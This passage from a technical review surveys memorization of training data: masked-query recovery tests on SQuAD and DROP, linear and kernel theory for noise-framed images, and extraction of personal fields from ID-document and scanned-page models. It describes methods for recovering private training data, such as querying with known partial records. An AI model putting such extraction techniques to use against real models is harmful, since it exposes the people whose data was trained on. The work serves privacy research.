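At ε = 0 the two distributions must be identical, so the algorithm is factorized. Ordinary differential privacy compares training runs on two datasets that differ in one record, whereas DrP compares the real algorithm with an idealized one that cannot tie x to y. Bombari and colleagues present the definition as a first step. They suggest that data augmentation (training on altered copies of the data) would move a model towards it, but they do not train a model to meet it. The limits on memorization they prove apply to ordinary differential privacy and a selective version of it.

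### From information to recovery rates

Calculating these quantities for a real network would require the probability of every possible set of weights. Bombari and colleagues replace them with something a tester can measure, at the price of six assumptions:

1. Training treats all records alike, so an average over records describes each of them. Shuffling makes this safe.
2. All possible answers are equally probable, each with probability c. This is doubtful, since small whole numbers are presumably more common answers than 76.5.
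3. A masked query is close to the best possible attack. This is doubtful too. A more skilful attacker might reword the question or query the model many times, and would then recover more.
4. On each masked query, the model is either almost certain of the true answer or gives it no more than its base probability c. Real models are often somewhere in between. The test counts an answer as recovered whenever it is the model's first choice, even if the model gives it a probability of only 30 percent.
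5. Without the known part, an attacker can do no better than draw an answer that comes from the right record with probability 1/n, where n is the number of training records.
6. The product nc is much larger than 1, so each possible answer occurs many times in the training data. This is reasonable for short numerical answers, but not for phone numbers, which usually belong to one person each.

The information I(W, Y; X) is the average over records of the logarithm of p(x | y, w)/p(x), the factor by which the model and the known part raise the probability of the true answer. The tester takes p(x | y, w) to be the probability that the model gives the true answer on a masked query. The logarithm is log(1/c) where the model is almost certain of the true answer, and zero where it does no better than the base probability c. When all answers are equally probable, log(1/c) equals H(X), so if the tester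 recovers a share r_tr of the training answers, the average is H(X) · r_tr.

The weights hold no information about the particular held-out records in the validation set, so for them I(W, Y; X) is just I(X; Y), and the same calculation gives H(X) · r_val. The difference between the two is the total that the model reveals. The fifth and sixth assumptions make the marginal part of it negligible, which leaves

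$$\mathrm{mem}^r \approx H(X)\,(r_{tr} - r_{val})$$

With 100 equally likely answers, H(X) is 6.6 bits, so a gap of 10 percentage points would mean an average leak of about 0.7 bits per question. Under the fourth assumption, this average comes from one question in ten leaking its answer completely and the other nine leaking nothing. Bombari and colleagues drop H(X) and report only the gap in recovery rates, because they could not control the entropy of the answers in real datasets.

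The sixth assumption matters most for the kind of data that motivated the theory. For the shuffled phone list, the formula counts all 23.3 bits as relational, although 13.3 of them are marginal. The gap is still a fair measure of the total leak, but it no longer separates information about the pairing from information about the numbers themselves.

Tiwari and colleagues combine a similar ratio with a minimum probability for the sequence itself. Their test needs no validation records, but it doesn't remove general correlations. Subtracting the validation rate from the training rate removes these correlations if the two sets are alike.

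### Deleting the digits

Bombari and colleagues experimented on two collections of reading-comprehension questions, SQuAD and DROP. Each record has a passage (the context), a question about it and an answer. In SQuAD, the answer always appears word for word in the passage, and 22 percent of the answers contain a digit. DROP has questions that require counting or arithmetic, so the answer is often missing from the passage, and 69 percent of its answers contain a digit.

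They masked the records by deleting every digit from the passage and left the question unchanged. One DROP passage gives the age structure of a county's population, including the 23.5 percent who are under 18, and the question is what percentage are not. After masking, only "% under the age of" remains of that figure, but the trained model still correctly answered 76.5. On a SQuAD passage about the date on which Beyoncé released a single, masking changed the model's answer from "February 6, 2016" to "February", the only part of the date left in the passage.

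The test uses two scores. Exact match (EM) requires the whole answer to be right. F1 gives partial credit for shared words, combining the share of the model's answer that is correct with the share of the correct answer that the model gave. "February" scores 0 on exact match but 50 percent on F1 when it is one of three words in the correct answer. F1 can therefore be well above zero when nothing has leaked.

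The table gives percentage scores for T5-small, a small language model from Google, on the numerical questions in SQuAD, and for NumNet+, a system designed for the DROP dataset, on DROP.

| | SQuAD, EM | SQuAD, F1 | DROP, EM | DROP, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full passage, training questions | 79.2 | 89.0 | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| Full passage, validation questions | 84.0 | 90.0 | 78.6 | 82.3 |
| Digits deleted, training questions | 0.1 | 23.5 | 35.8 | 39.2 |
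| Digits deleted, validation questions | 1.9 | 26.0 | 31.5 | 34.7 |

On SQuAD, the model recovered almost nothing, and the gap between training and validation scores was slightly negative. On DROP, NumNet+ scored about 4 points higher on the training answers than on the validation answers, on both exact match and F1. T5-small had a much larger gap on DROP, averaging 10.9 points on exact match and 9.6 on F1 over the later part of training.

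A larger version, T5-base, memorized faster. Its gap after 40 epochs (passes through the training data) was already larger than that of T5-small after 100. It also answered ordinary questions better, so choosing the more accurate model may also mean choosing the one that leaks more. For T5-small on DROP, the gap appeared from epoch 10, while accuracy on validation questions kept rising until epoch 50, so stopping training early enough to prevent the gap would have made the model less accurate.

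### Why DROP and not SQuAD

Bombari and colleagues link memorization to overfitting. They found little of it on SQuAD, perhaps because a model can lower its training error by learning to find the answer in the passage. When the passage did not contain the answer, T5-small learned to associate whatever string happened to be in the passage or the question with the right answer.

Later work on larger models supports this explanation. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions from four fields, including law and health, and put eight documents in front of each question. In some runs all eight documents came from the question's own field, and in others none did. The models trained with relevant documents did better on new questions when supporting documents were available, and worse when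 there were none. They were also easier to mislead with documents that supported a wrong answer.

Uzunoglu and colleagues explain this with a short proof. A model can always ignore extra context, so the minimum information about the task that its weights need for a given accuracy never rises as the context grows. This does not prove that training finds the solution that stores less, but the experiments suggest that it often does. This tendency would also explain why NumNet+ memorized less than T5-small, since a system designed for arithmetic can work out more of DROP's answers from the passage. The evidence is indirect because Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the models' knowledge of a field, not their recall of particular training questions.

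### What could distort the gap

Validation questions in both SQuAD and DROP have extra acceptable answers, which raise validation scores and made the SQuAD gap negative. With the full passage, T5-small's exact-match score was 4.8 points higher on SQuAD's validation questions than on the questions it was trained on. The small negative gap on SQuAD therefore does not rule out leakage, and for the same reason the true DROP gaps are probably somewhat larger than reported.

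Bombari and colleagues restricted the SQuAD test to numerical questions but scored DROP as a whole, and about 31 percent of DROP's answers contain no digit. Many of those answers remain visible in the passage after the digits are deleted, which could account for a large part of the 31.5 percent that NumNet+ got right on validation questions. It could also inflate the gap between training and validation accuracy, since a model that overfits will do better on its own training questions even when nothing is missing. This effect is probably small for NumNet+, whose training and validation scores on full passages differed by only 1.3 points. T5-small overfitted more, so overfitting may explain a larger part of its 10.9-point gap.

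Google had also pretrained T5 on web pages, which were the source of both datasets. If the model had retained some passages from pretraining, it could have recovered answers to both training and validation questions, and the subtraction would remove those answers. The gap therefore estimates only what fine-tuning added, not everything the model retained about these texts.

Bombari and colleagues trained no reference model. Both datasets contain several questions about each passage, so a reference model trained without one question would still have seen others about the same passage, and might have learned the same number from them. When memorization is measured by the gap between training and validation questions, it includes whatever the model learned from these related questions. That measure is more useful for a patient whose details appear in several notes, but it does not show the effect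 of leaving out a single record.

### Asking newer models without the passage

T5 and NumNet+ date from 2020 or earlier. Researchers have since run simpler versions of the experiment on much larger models, usually by removing the whole passage. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on questions from three benchmarks without their passages. By exact match, the models answered 23 to 35 percent of the questions in 2WikiMQA, 26 to 41 percent in HotpotQA and 7 to 27 percent in MuSiQue. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest on HotpotQA and MuSiQue and tied for highest on 2WikiMQA.

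Fang and colleagues take these scores as a sign that the models memorized the benchmarks, but the questions are about public facts, which a model could have learned from an encyclopedia without training on the benchmark. Their second test, which rewords the question and keeps the passage, gave mixed results. Qwen3-8B fell from 83 to 50 percent on 2WikiMQA, as one would expect if it had memorized the original wording. Phi-4 rose from 63 to 80 percent, and Claude 3 Haiku from 60 to 70.

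*MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of long documents, shows more clearly what models can answer on their own. Average accuracy fell from 73 percent with the document to 31 percent without it. Without the document, the models still correctly gave 2030 as the target year for malaria goals, which is widely reported. But when asked how many obstacles a particular document described, they answered "many" when the correct answer was two. An attacker after private facts wants details specific to one document, and the models did badly on these.

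*Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026) reports similar figures for stronger models. Given only a film's title and year, Gemini Pro 3.1, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 answered 39 to 41 percent of the questions about it correctly, where guessing would give 25 percent. The benchmark excludes 151 of 779 questions to bring the average down to chance. The paper describes the above-chance accuracy as memorization, but much of it could come from reviews and plot summaries.

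Two studies bear more directly on whether pretraining could have affected the SQuAD result. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) compared models pretrained with and without the SQuAD test questions and then fine-tuned in the same way. Pretraining on the test questions raised exact match from about 42 percent to over 53, with the passages available. The models pretrained without the questions provide the reference that Bombari and colleagues lacked. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its own models, found that much of SQuAD overlapped with the pretraining text by a loose criterion, but that the overlap did not raise scores. The two results are compatible if the overlapping text was mostly the passages without their questions and answers. In that case the models had processed y, but not the link between y and x.

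### Controls for a lucky completion

Some testers hide part of the question itself. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives models the opening of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and checks whether they can complete the problem text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6 percent of the problems when given the first 60 percent of the text, and for 39.2 percent when given the first 40 percent. It also correctly answered 63.8 percent of the problems when given only the first 80 percent of the text.

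Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, checked how often such a test goes wrong. He ran it on seven open models and used 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics contest, as controls. The 2026 problems came out after all seven models. Given the first 60 percent of an AIME problem, no model reproduced the rest exactly, which supports the result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Given the first 80 percent, the models did so in 8.6 percent of cases, because contest problems often end in a short request such as "Find m+n". Short remainders were also easier to complete on MATH-500. If close matches count, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 31.5 percent of the problems with at most eight words missing and 5.5 percent of those with at least 25 missing. Most answers in a question-answering test, or in a patient record, are shorter than eight words.

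To filter out predictable endings, Anand compared each model with models from other families on the same problem and kept only the completions that the others could not produce. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was given 60 percent of each problem, this filter cut its share of close matches from 22.6 to 11.4 percent. For models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, the share fell below 2 percent. The models from other families stood in for reference models, so none had to be trained, but they are imperfect substitutes because they may have trained on the same benchmark.

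Finding no recall is weaker evidence than finding some. Anand also tested two models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math models. They showed almost none of the recall that their parent models are known for, although their starting weights presumably held it. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) uses a finer scale than right or wrong. It reveals the description of a software bug piece by piece, without the code, and records whether a model recalls nothing, the affected files, the logic of the fix or the actual patch. Such a scale would detect partial leaks that exact match misses.

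Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turn the comparison with held-out text into a formal test for single sequences. The tester gathers N control sequences that resemble the candidate in source, format and length but were not in the training data, and has the model assign a probability to each. The candidate's p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate}}{N+1}$$

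If a tester has 999 controls and four score at least as high as the candidate, the p-value is 5/1000, or 0.5 percent, so the tester can claim memorization at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. That rate applies to each candidate separately, so someone who tests 10,000 sequences that were never in the data should expect up to 100 false claims.

Cooper and colleagues tried this on Wikipedia text with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public. The model reproduced 7.54 percent of ten-token endings (a token is a word or a piece of one) from training pages and 1.84 percent of those from newer pages. So about 24 percent of the apparent extractions were not evidence of memorization.

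For question answering, the controls would be validation questions with as many acceptable answers as the training questions, and the score would be the probability the model gives the true answer after the digits are removed. This would remove the bias that made the SQuAD gap negative. It would also identify individual exposed answers, whereas the difference in rates gives only an average. None of these studies has done this for a current model fine-tuned on question answering. The evidence that such fine-tuning makes a model associate answers with masked passages still comes mainly from small, old models, and the figures for current models reflect both memorized benchmarks and general knowledge in unknown proportions.

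### Leaked pairs

*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) examines AI agents that store notes from past sessions. With all six memory systems tested, the agents disclosed sensitive relations during ordinary tasks, although no single session had stated them. The agents joined the two halves of a relation from different records. A definition that requires x and y to be in the same training record does not cover this case, and training the model differently would not prevent it.

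Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Evidence*, study pairs in training data. They fine-tuned three models that read text from images, using 5,000 identity documents at a time, and then gave them images with no readable text. They counted a leak when the output matched two of three private fields (family name, given name and document number) from the same training document. On the DocXPand-25k dataset, 83.5 percent of LLaVA-1.5's outputs contained an exact match, compared with 18.9 percent of Idefics2's.

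The measured leakage depends heavily on the scoring rule. On another dataset, IDNet, LLaVA-1.5 leaked in 91 percent of cases if a similarity of 0.8 counted as a match, and in 0.4 percent if the fields had to match exactly. Xu and colleagues compared the outputs with all the training identities and had no held-out identities as a control, so most of the matches under the looser rule may be near misses. Exact matches on a document number are much harder to explain by chance.

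The attacks also exposed far fewer people than the leak rates suggest. When Xu and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 1,000 unrelated photographs, it leaked an identity in 95.5 percent of cases, but only 32 different identities appeared. Cropped faces from identity documents produced a lower leak rate, 82.5 percent, but 55 identities. In a further test with 1,300 written prompts, about 66 percent of the outputs contained an exact pair of given name and document number, but only 55 distinct pairs appeared. About 300 of those prompts were general questions and the rest used given names from the training data, so most of the people named cannot have had their own number revealed. An attacker looking for a particular person would usually have received someone else's details.

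## Images with a noise border: why a masked query can return the right label

The question-answering tests left some doubt about how many answers the models had memorized, since they could have worked out or guessed some of them. Researchers can remove that doubt by making the known part of each record pure noise. Random pixels give no clue to a hidden label, so a model that returns the right label for them more often than chance must have linked the two in training. This setting is also simple enough that researchers can explain mathematically why a model stores such a link when the noise doesn't help with its task.

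### A linear model that stores its answers

Bombari and colleagues begin with a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Each record has one useful number x and a list y of d irrelevant numbers, and the model has to output x. The sensible solution gives x a weight of 1 and every entry of y a weight of 0. With these weights, the masked query (0, y) returns 0 and reveals nothing about x.

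Training reaches this solution when there are more records than entries in y (d < n). Each record is an equation that the weights must satisfy, and only this solution satisfies them all. When y has at least as many entries as there are records, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and some of them reproduce x from y alone. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. If all weights start at zero, it ends at the perfect fit with the smallest weights, which uses every input that helps produce the answer, relevant or not.

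With a single training record, the final weights are a multiple of the record itself:

$$w = \frac{x}{x^2 + |y|^2}\,(x,\, y), \qquad f(0, y) = \frac{x\,|y|^2}{x^2 + |y|^2}$$

Here |y|² is the sum of the squares of the entries in y, and f(0, y) is the answer to the masked query. Suppose x is 2 and y has 100 entries, each +1 or −1, so |y|² is 100. The model gives x a weight of only 0.04, so nearly all of its output on the full record comes from the weights on y, and the masked query returns 2 × 100/104 = 1.92.

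The attacker can remove the remaining error with one more query, which has a 1 in x's position and zeros everywhere else. The model returns its weight on x, 0.0385, and dividing 1.923 by 1 − 0.0385 gives exactly 2. With many records, the masked queries shrink every hidden value by the same factor, so the extra query corrects all of them. Bombari and colleagues print the general solution with a plus sign that should be a minus, but the attack works as they describe. They compare y to a decryption key. Someone without y learns next to nothing about x from the weights, so almost all of the leak is relational memorization.

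The size of the leak depends on how far d exceeds n. If all the numbers are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the general solution implies that a masked query returns a share of x close to 1 − n/d. With 300 records (n) and 2,000 entries in y (d), that is about 85 percent. The share falls towards zero as d approaches n.

Near that point, the leak also changes during training. Bombari and colleagues simulated a model with 1,000 records and 1,000 entries in y. Memorization rose at first and then fell, because the model first fit the targets with the weights on y and later relied more on the weight on x. With 2,000 entries and 300 records, memorization and learning rose together. Stopping early is therefore not always safer. The first model would leak more if training stopped halfway than if it ran to the end, whereas T5-small on the DROP questions leaked more the longer it trained.

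### Pictures in a frame of noise

Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, extended the analysis to image classifiers, using the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They added a border of random noise around each training image, 10 pixels wide for the digits and 8 for the photographs. The noise fills about 66 percent of each bordered digit and 56 percent of each bordered photograph.

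The picture is the hidden part x, and the noise frame around it is the known part y. The attacker wants the picture's label, which depends only on x. After training, the attacker sets the picture to zero and queries the model with the frame alone. The frames work like canaries, so with balanced classes the attack must beat a recovery rate of 50 percent for two classes and 10 percent for ten.

### Stability and feature alignment

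The theory covers models that turn an input z into a long list of numbers φ(z), its features, and then apply a linear model to them. Training changes only the weights of the linear model. There are more features than records, so the model fits every training label exactly, as the earlier linear model did when d was at least n.

Take one training record z = (x, y) with label g. Let f be the model trained on all the data and f₋ the model trained without this record. Bombari and Mondelli define the stability of the model with respect to the record as the change that the record makes to the output for any query q:

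$$S(q) = f(q) - f_{-}(q)$$

Despite the name, a large value of S means the model is unstable. For the record itself, f returns the true label, so S(z) = g − f₋(z). This is the error the model would have made on the record without training on it. The average of its square over records is the generalization error R, the mean squared error on new inputs.

Feature alignment measures how far a change at the record carries over to another input. Some of the record's features can be built by combining the features of the other training records. Let u be the part that cannot. The alignment between a query q and the record z is

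$$F(q, z) = \frac{\varphi(q) \cdot u}{u \cdot u}$$

F(q, z) is 1 when q is the record z itself and 0 when q shares nothing with u, and S(q) = F(q, z) · S(z). When z is added to the training data, the weights have to change to fit its label without disturbing the fit to any other record. The smallest such change is along u. It moves the output for z by S(z) and the output for any other input in proportion to how much of u that input contains.

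The one-record example is a special case in which u is the whole record, because there are no other records. Its alignment with the masked query is 100/104, or 0.96. Without the record the model would return 0, so S(z) is 2, and the product of the alignment and S(z) is 1.92 again.

### From generalization error to recovery

In the models that Bombari and Mondelli study, the alignment between a record and its masked query is nearly the same for every record, so a constant γ can replace it. The output for the masked query q is then

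$$f(q) = f_{-}(q) + \gamma\,\bigl(g - f_{-}(z)\bigr)$$

The first term has nothing to do with g, because neither the query nor the other training records contain any information about this picture. Any link between the output and the hidden label must come from the second term. The covariance measures how strongly the output and the label vary together across records:

$$\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(f(q), g\bigr) = \gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(S(z), g\bigr) \le \gamma\,\sqrt{R}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(g)}$$

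The inequality holds because a covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of S(z) is at most √R.

Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 in equal numbers. Their variance is then 1, and a model that returned every hidden label exactly would have a covariance of 1. If γ is 0.25 and the generalization error is 0.16, the covariance is at most 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. If more training data cuts the error to 0.04, the limit falls to 0.05, because a model that predicts new pictures well has little left to store about each one.

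The equality, unlike the upper limit that follows it, can show that a leak exists. It implies that the covariance is positive unless the model without the record already predicts the label as well as a perfect model would. The leak is larger when that model's prediction is further from the true label. If the true label is 1 and the model without the record would have predicted 0.95, training on the record raises the answer to the masked query by only 0.0125. If it would have predicted 0.2, the answer rises by 0.2. Unusual pictures are therefore the most exposed, because the rest of the data do not help to classify them.

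The comparison works less well between different models, because a larger model can change γ as well as R. That may be why T5-base leaked more than T5-small on DROP even though it was more accurate.

### What determines the alignment

Bombari and Mondelli calculate γ for two simplified neural networks. A random-features model is a two-layer network whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the second layer. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) model is the linear approximation of a two-layer network around its random initial weights. Each of its features is the rate at which the network's output changes when one weight changes. The NTK model is a good description of a very wide network whose weights barely move in training.

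In both models γ depends on the share α of the input that the frame takes up and on the activation function, the curve that each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. Any such curve is a sum of standard curves called Hermite polynomials. The first is a straight line, the second a parabola, and later ones bend back and forth more often. When two inputs share a fraction α of their numbers and the rest is unrelated, their weighted sums inside a neuron have a correlation of α. Applying the l-th Hermite polynomial changes that correlation to α to the power l, so a partial copy of an input resembles the whole less as l increases.

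For the NTK model the result is exact in the limit of large dimensions:

$$\gamma_{\mathrm{NTK}} = \alpha\,\frac{\sum_{l \ge 1} \mu_l'^2\,\alpha^l}{\sum_{l \ge 1} \mu_l'^2}$$

The μ′ are the weights of the Hermite polynomials in the slope of the activation function. If the slope consists of a constant and the first polynomial, the sums reduce to one term and γ is α², which is 0.25 for a frame that makes up half the input. With the seventh polynomial instead of the first, γ is α⁸, or about 0.004 for the same frame. The table shows γ for a low-order, a middle and a high-order activation function of this kind.

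| Share of the input in the frame | Low-order (α²) | Middle (α⁴) | High-order (α⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.00002 |
| 50 percent | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| 56 percent (framed photographs) | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| 66 percent (framed digits) | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

For random features, Bombari and Mondelli prove only that γ is at most 1 and at least about

$$\frac{\sum_{l \ge 2} \mu_l^2\,\alpha^l}{\sum_{l \ge 1} \mu_l^2}$$

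where the μ are the weights of the polynomials in the activation function itself. With equal parts of the first and second polynomials and half the input in the frame, this minimum is 0.125. With the first and fourth it is 0.03. These are minimum values, so they suggest that the first activation function leaks more but do not prove it.

Neither figure is a recovery rate, because the attacker sees the sum of the two terms in f(q), and the first term varies from query to query for reasons unrelated to the label. With a γ of 0.25, she could recover nearly every label if that variation is small, or few more than chance if it is large.

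### What the experiments found

The random-features model had 100,000 neurons. On synthetic data with 1,000 input numbers and two classes, more training records raised accuracy on new inputs and lowered the recovery rate. Accuracy on new inputs hardly changed when the frame grew from 25 to 50 percent of the input or when the activation function changed, but the recovery rate was higher with the larger frame and with the low-order activation function, as the theory predicts. In another test with 200 training records, the recovery rate rose steadily as the frame took up more of the input, while accuracy on new inputs stayed flat. Two models can therefore be equally accurate on new inputs but leak different amounts of their training data.

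The NTK model had 100 neurons and distinguished the digit 1 from 7, or cats from ships. More data again improved accuracy on new pictures and reduced the number of labels recovered from frames, and the high-order activation function leaked less than the low-order one.

The theory does not cover networks that learn their own features, so Bombari and Mondelli also trained a fully connected network, a small convolutional network and two versions of ResNet, a deep network widely used for images. The image tasks had ten classes. As the training set grew, all the networks became better at classifying new pictures and worse at returning the right label for a frame alone. Results for every model are averaged over 10 independent trials.

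These results are strong evidence that the networks memorized the link between frame and label, but weaker evidence about the risk from real attackers. The attacker had the exact noise from the training image, and Bombari and Mondelli leave open what happens when the attacker has only a similar frame. The experiments also recover only the label and none of the picture, and the label is just one bit when there are two classes.

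The proofs also replace the picture with another one drawn at random, while the experiments blank it out. The covariance formula accounts for the new picture, but a real classifier shown a truck inside the noise border from a training image of a cat may answer "truck". Blanking the picture removes that competing signal, so it probably helps the attacker.

*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) extends the theory to a two-layer convolutional network. Half of each input carries the label's signal and the other half is noise. When the signal is weak compared with the noise, the network is likely to memorize the noise. The paper also finds that such a network is less stable at the memorized records and can forget them more easily, which would help a developer who has to remove someone's data.

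### When the background is related to the label

Real backgrounds are rarely pure noise. Boats are usually on water, so a blue background is a clue to the label even in a photograph the model did not train on. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyse this case for linear regression. They replace the object with an unrelated one, keep the background, and measure the covariance between the model's output and the original label.

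Without regularization, a penalty that keeps the weights small, this covariance is zero on average if there are enough records to determine the weights. The model can then work out that only the object matters. With the penalty, the covariance becomes positive, because the model can make its weights smaller by dividing the work between two related inputs. In a version with one number for the object, one for the background and a correlation ρ between them, the covariance is

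$$\frac{\rho^2\,\tau}{(1+\tau)^2 - \rho^2}$$

where τ grows with the penalty. At ρ = 0.9 it is zero without a penalty and about 0.2 at τ = 0.1.

The penalty that gives the lowest error on new data lies in a range where the covariance is positive and still rising. A developer who tunes a model for accuracy will therefore make it rely somewhat on the background. Unlike with the noise frames, lowering the error can strengthen the attack, but it does so through correlation rather than memorization. The 2025 analysis also shows that a random-features model behaves like a linear model with a penalty whose strength depends on the number of neurons, so developers may get this effect without choosing it.

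Tests on real photographs have to separate these two sources of success. Experiments in which a model names an object from its background are meant to do this.

### Labels that no rule predicts

The bound on recovery uses the average error, which can hide records whose labels do not follow the general pattern. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies training data in which most labels follow a rule and the rest are random, so a model can reproduce the random labels only by memorizing them. The paper tests models on new inputs to measure how well they apply the rule, and on the randomly labelled training inputs to measure how many of those labels they have memorized.

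A linear model could not both store the random labels and apply the rule well. A random-features model with infinitely many neurons and the ReLU activation function could do both, storing nearly all the random labels. It learns the rule through the linear part of the activation function and stores the random labels through the higher-order part. For ReLU, the higher-order part is about 0.6 times as large as the linear part. For erf, a smoother function, it is only 0.3 times as large, and the model with erf did not do both tasks at once. In an experiment based on CIFAR-10, deeper networks that learned their own features applied the rule better and still stored the random labels.

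A model that is accurate on new data can therefore still leak. For a record with a random label, the error g − f₋(z) stays large however much data the model trains on, because the other records don't help predict that label.

This need not conflict with the NTK result, where high-order activation functions leaked less, because Farné and colleagues query the model with the complete input. The complete input always has an alignment of 1 with itself, while a frame that covers half of it has an alignment of only 0.004 in the high-order case. A high-order activation function may thus store a label firmly but return it only to someone who has almost the whole record.

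Errors in labels also change the result for linear models. When every target was exactly x, a model with more records than dimensions put no weight on the irrelevant numbers. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, add random label errors to a similar model, in which each record carries a "barcode" of d irrelevant random numbers. The model now gives the barcode some weight, because by chance the numbers in a finite dataset always match some of the errors. A masked query made from the barcode would return a trace of that record's own error. These weights raise the model's error on clean data by

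$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n - r - d - 1}$$

where σ² is the variance of the label noise and r is the number of useful inputs. With 100 barcode numbers, 10 useful inputs and 1,000 records, the increase is 11 percent of σ². With 10,000 records it is 1 percent. The effect fades as data accumulate but does not stop at a threshold.

Bernstein and colleagues also tried to remove memorized records after training. They added 500 images of pure noise with random labels to CIFAR-10 and trained a 20-layer ResNet until it classified every training image correctly. They then kept only the weight directions to which the model's outputs are most sensitive on average over the data. This averaging tends to exclude directions that matter for only one record. In the first layer, keeping about 45 directions preserved nearly all the accuracy on real photographs, while accuracy on the noise images fell from 100 to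 below 30 percent, still well above the 10 percent expected by chance. In the last layer, the method did not separate the noise images from the photographs at all. The method also cannot delete a chosen person's record.

### Recovering the picture itself

A classifier has to store only one label per image, but recovering the image means recovering thousands of numbers. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (Iurada, Bombari and colleagues, 2025) estimates how large a model must be to fit the labels and how large it must be for the images to be recoverable. To fit n labels, a random-features model needs about n adjustable weights. The paper's analysis and experiments put the threshold for reconstructing all n training images at about n times d weights, where d is the number of values in an image. With 100 CIFAR-10 images of 3,072 values each, the model fitted the labels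 with about 100 weights, but reconstruction became possible only at around 300,000. At ten times that number, the recovered images all looked very similar to the originals. The attacker in this work reads the weights and does not need to query the model.

Image generators can return a training picture to someone who only sends queries. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, and a conditional one also receives a condition y, such as a caption or a blurred version of the image. *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studies models trained on image-condition pairs in which each condition belongs to a single image. Given the condition y from a training pair, the model minimizes its training error by returning exactly the paired image x.

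They prove for a random-features model that the training error falls as the model gets wider, and that a more informative condition lowers it at every width. To test this, they trained networks on 32,768 small grey portraits from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The conditions were the same portraits averaged down to 8 × 8, 4 × 4 or 2 × 2 pixels. They counted an output as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. With more detailed conditions, copying began in smaller networks. With 2 × 2 conditions, only 4.5 percent of the widest network's outputs were copies.

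Part of this pattern comes from how Kim and Lee measure copying. Their test compares the output with the full image, although an attacker with an 8 × 8 version already holds much of the picture. In their theory for conditions that give part of the image without noise, the strength of the condition makes no difference if only the part it doesn't reveal is counted. A more detailed condition therefore brings the output closer to the original, but the model may not have memorized any more of what the attacker was missing.

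Given conditions from outside the training data, the model almost never copied training images. The rate was below 0.2 percent in every setting except the widest network with 2 × 2 conditions, where it was 1.9 percent. But when the condition was detailed and the network wide, outputs for the same condition were still nearly identical. Kim and Lee call this malign generalization, because the model predicts the average image well but loses the natural variety around it. An attacker who keeps getting the same face from one condition therefore can't conclude that the model memorized a photograph, because it would do the same for a person whose picture it never trained on.

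## Documents with the answer blanked out

In the noise-frame experiments, the hidden part was a label with two or ten possible values. In a scanned document, it can be any text on the page, such as a person's name or a ticket number, and the rest of the page often contains clues to it. Pinto and colleagues tested whether models that answer questions about scanned pages can return text that a tester has erased, and how much their success depends on having been trained on that text.

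The data come from *DocVQA* (Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar, 2020), a set of 50,000 questions about 12,767 page images, with 39,463 of the questions in the training part. The pages come from documents of the tobacco, food, drug, fossil-fuel and chemical industries, mostly from 1960 to 2000. The question writers copied each answer word for word from the page, so a tester can erase the answer by covering that text. Guessing the most common training answer every time, without seeing the page, would be right for less than 1 percent of the test questions.

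Pinto and colleagues fine-tuned three models on these questions. Donut, with 176 million parameters, and Pix2Struct, with 282 million or 1.3 billion, specialize in documents. PaLI-3, with 5 billion, had already been trained on images and text from the web. All three take the page as an image, without separate software to convert it to text. The researchers used the error on validation questions to decide when to stop training, as a careful developer would.

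The known part y is the exact training question plus the page with the answer covered, and the hidden part x is the answer. Pinto and colleagues used text-recognition software to find the answer wherever it appeared on the page and covered each occurrence with a white box. The software sometimes missed one, so the model could read the answer and the test would wrongly count this as a leak. The researchers therefore checked their canaries by hand. They also removed those whose answers a reader could work out, such as a missing number in a sequence or the total of a list of amounts, and kept 4,654 canaries.

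### Extractable and memorized answers

An answer is extractable if the model returns it when given the masked query, and E is the set of canaries whose answers are extractable. A model can answer some of these without having memorized the page. G is the set of canaries that a reference model, trained without them, could still answer. The memorized canaries, M, are those in E but not in G. The reference model had about 12 percent fewer training questions but did as well on new pages, so the comparison was fair.

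For Donut at its highest resolution, 2,560 by 1,920 pixels, M contained 63 answers, or 1.4 percent of the canaries. When the attack failed, the models typically output other text from the page. An attacker may therefore be able to identify many of the failures, because an answer that appears elsewhere on the page is probably wrong.

The count rose as Pinto and colleagues trained Donut at lower resolutions, first to 109, then to 168, and at the lowest resolution to 756, or 16 percent of the canaries. Pix2Struct had memorized about 94 answers. For PaLI-3 at high resolution, most of the extractable answers were also in G.

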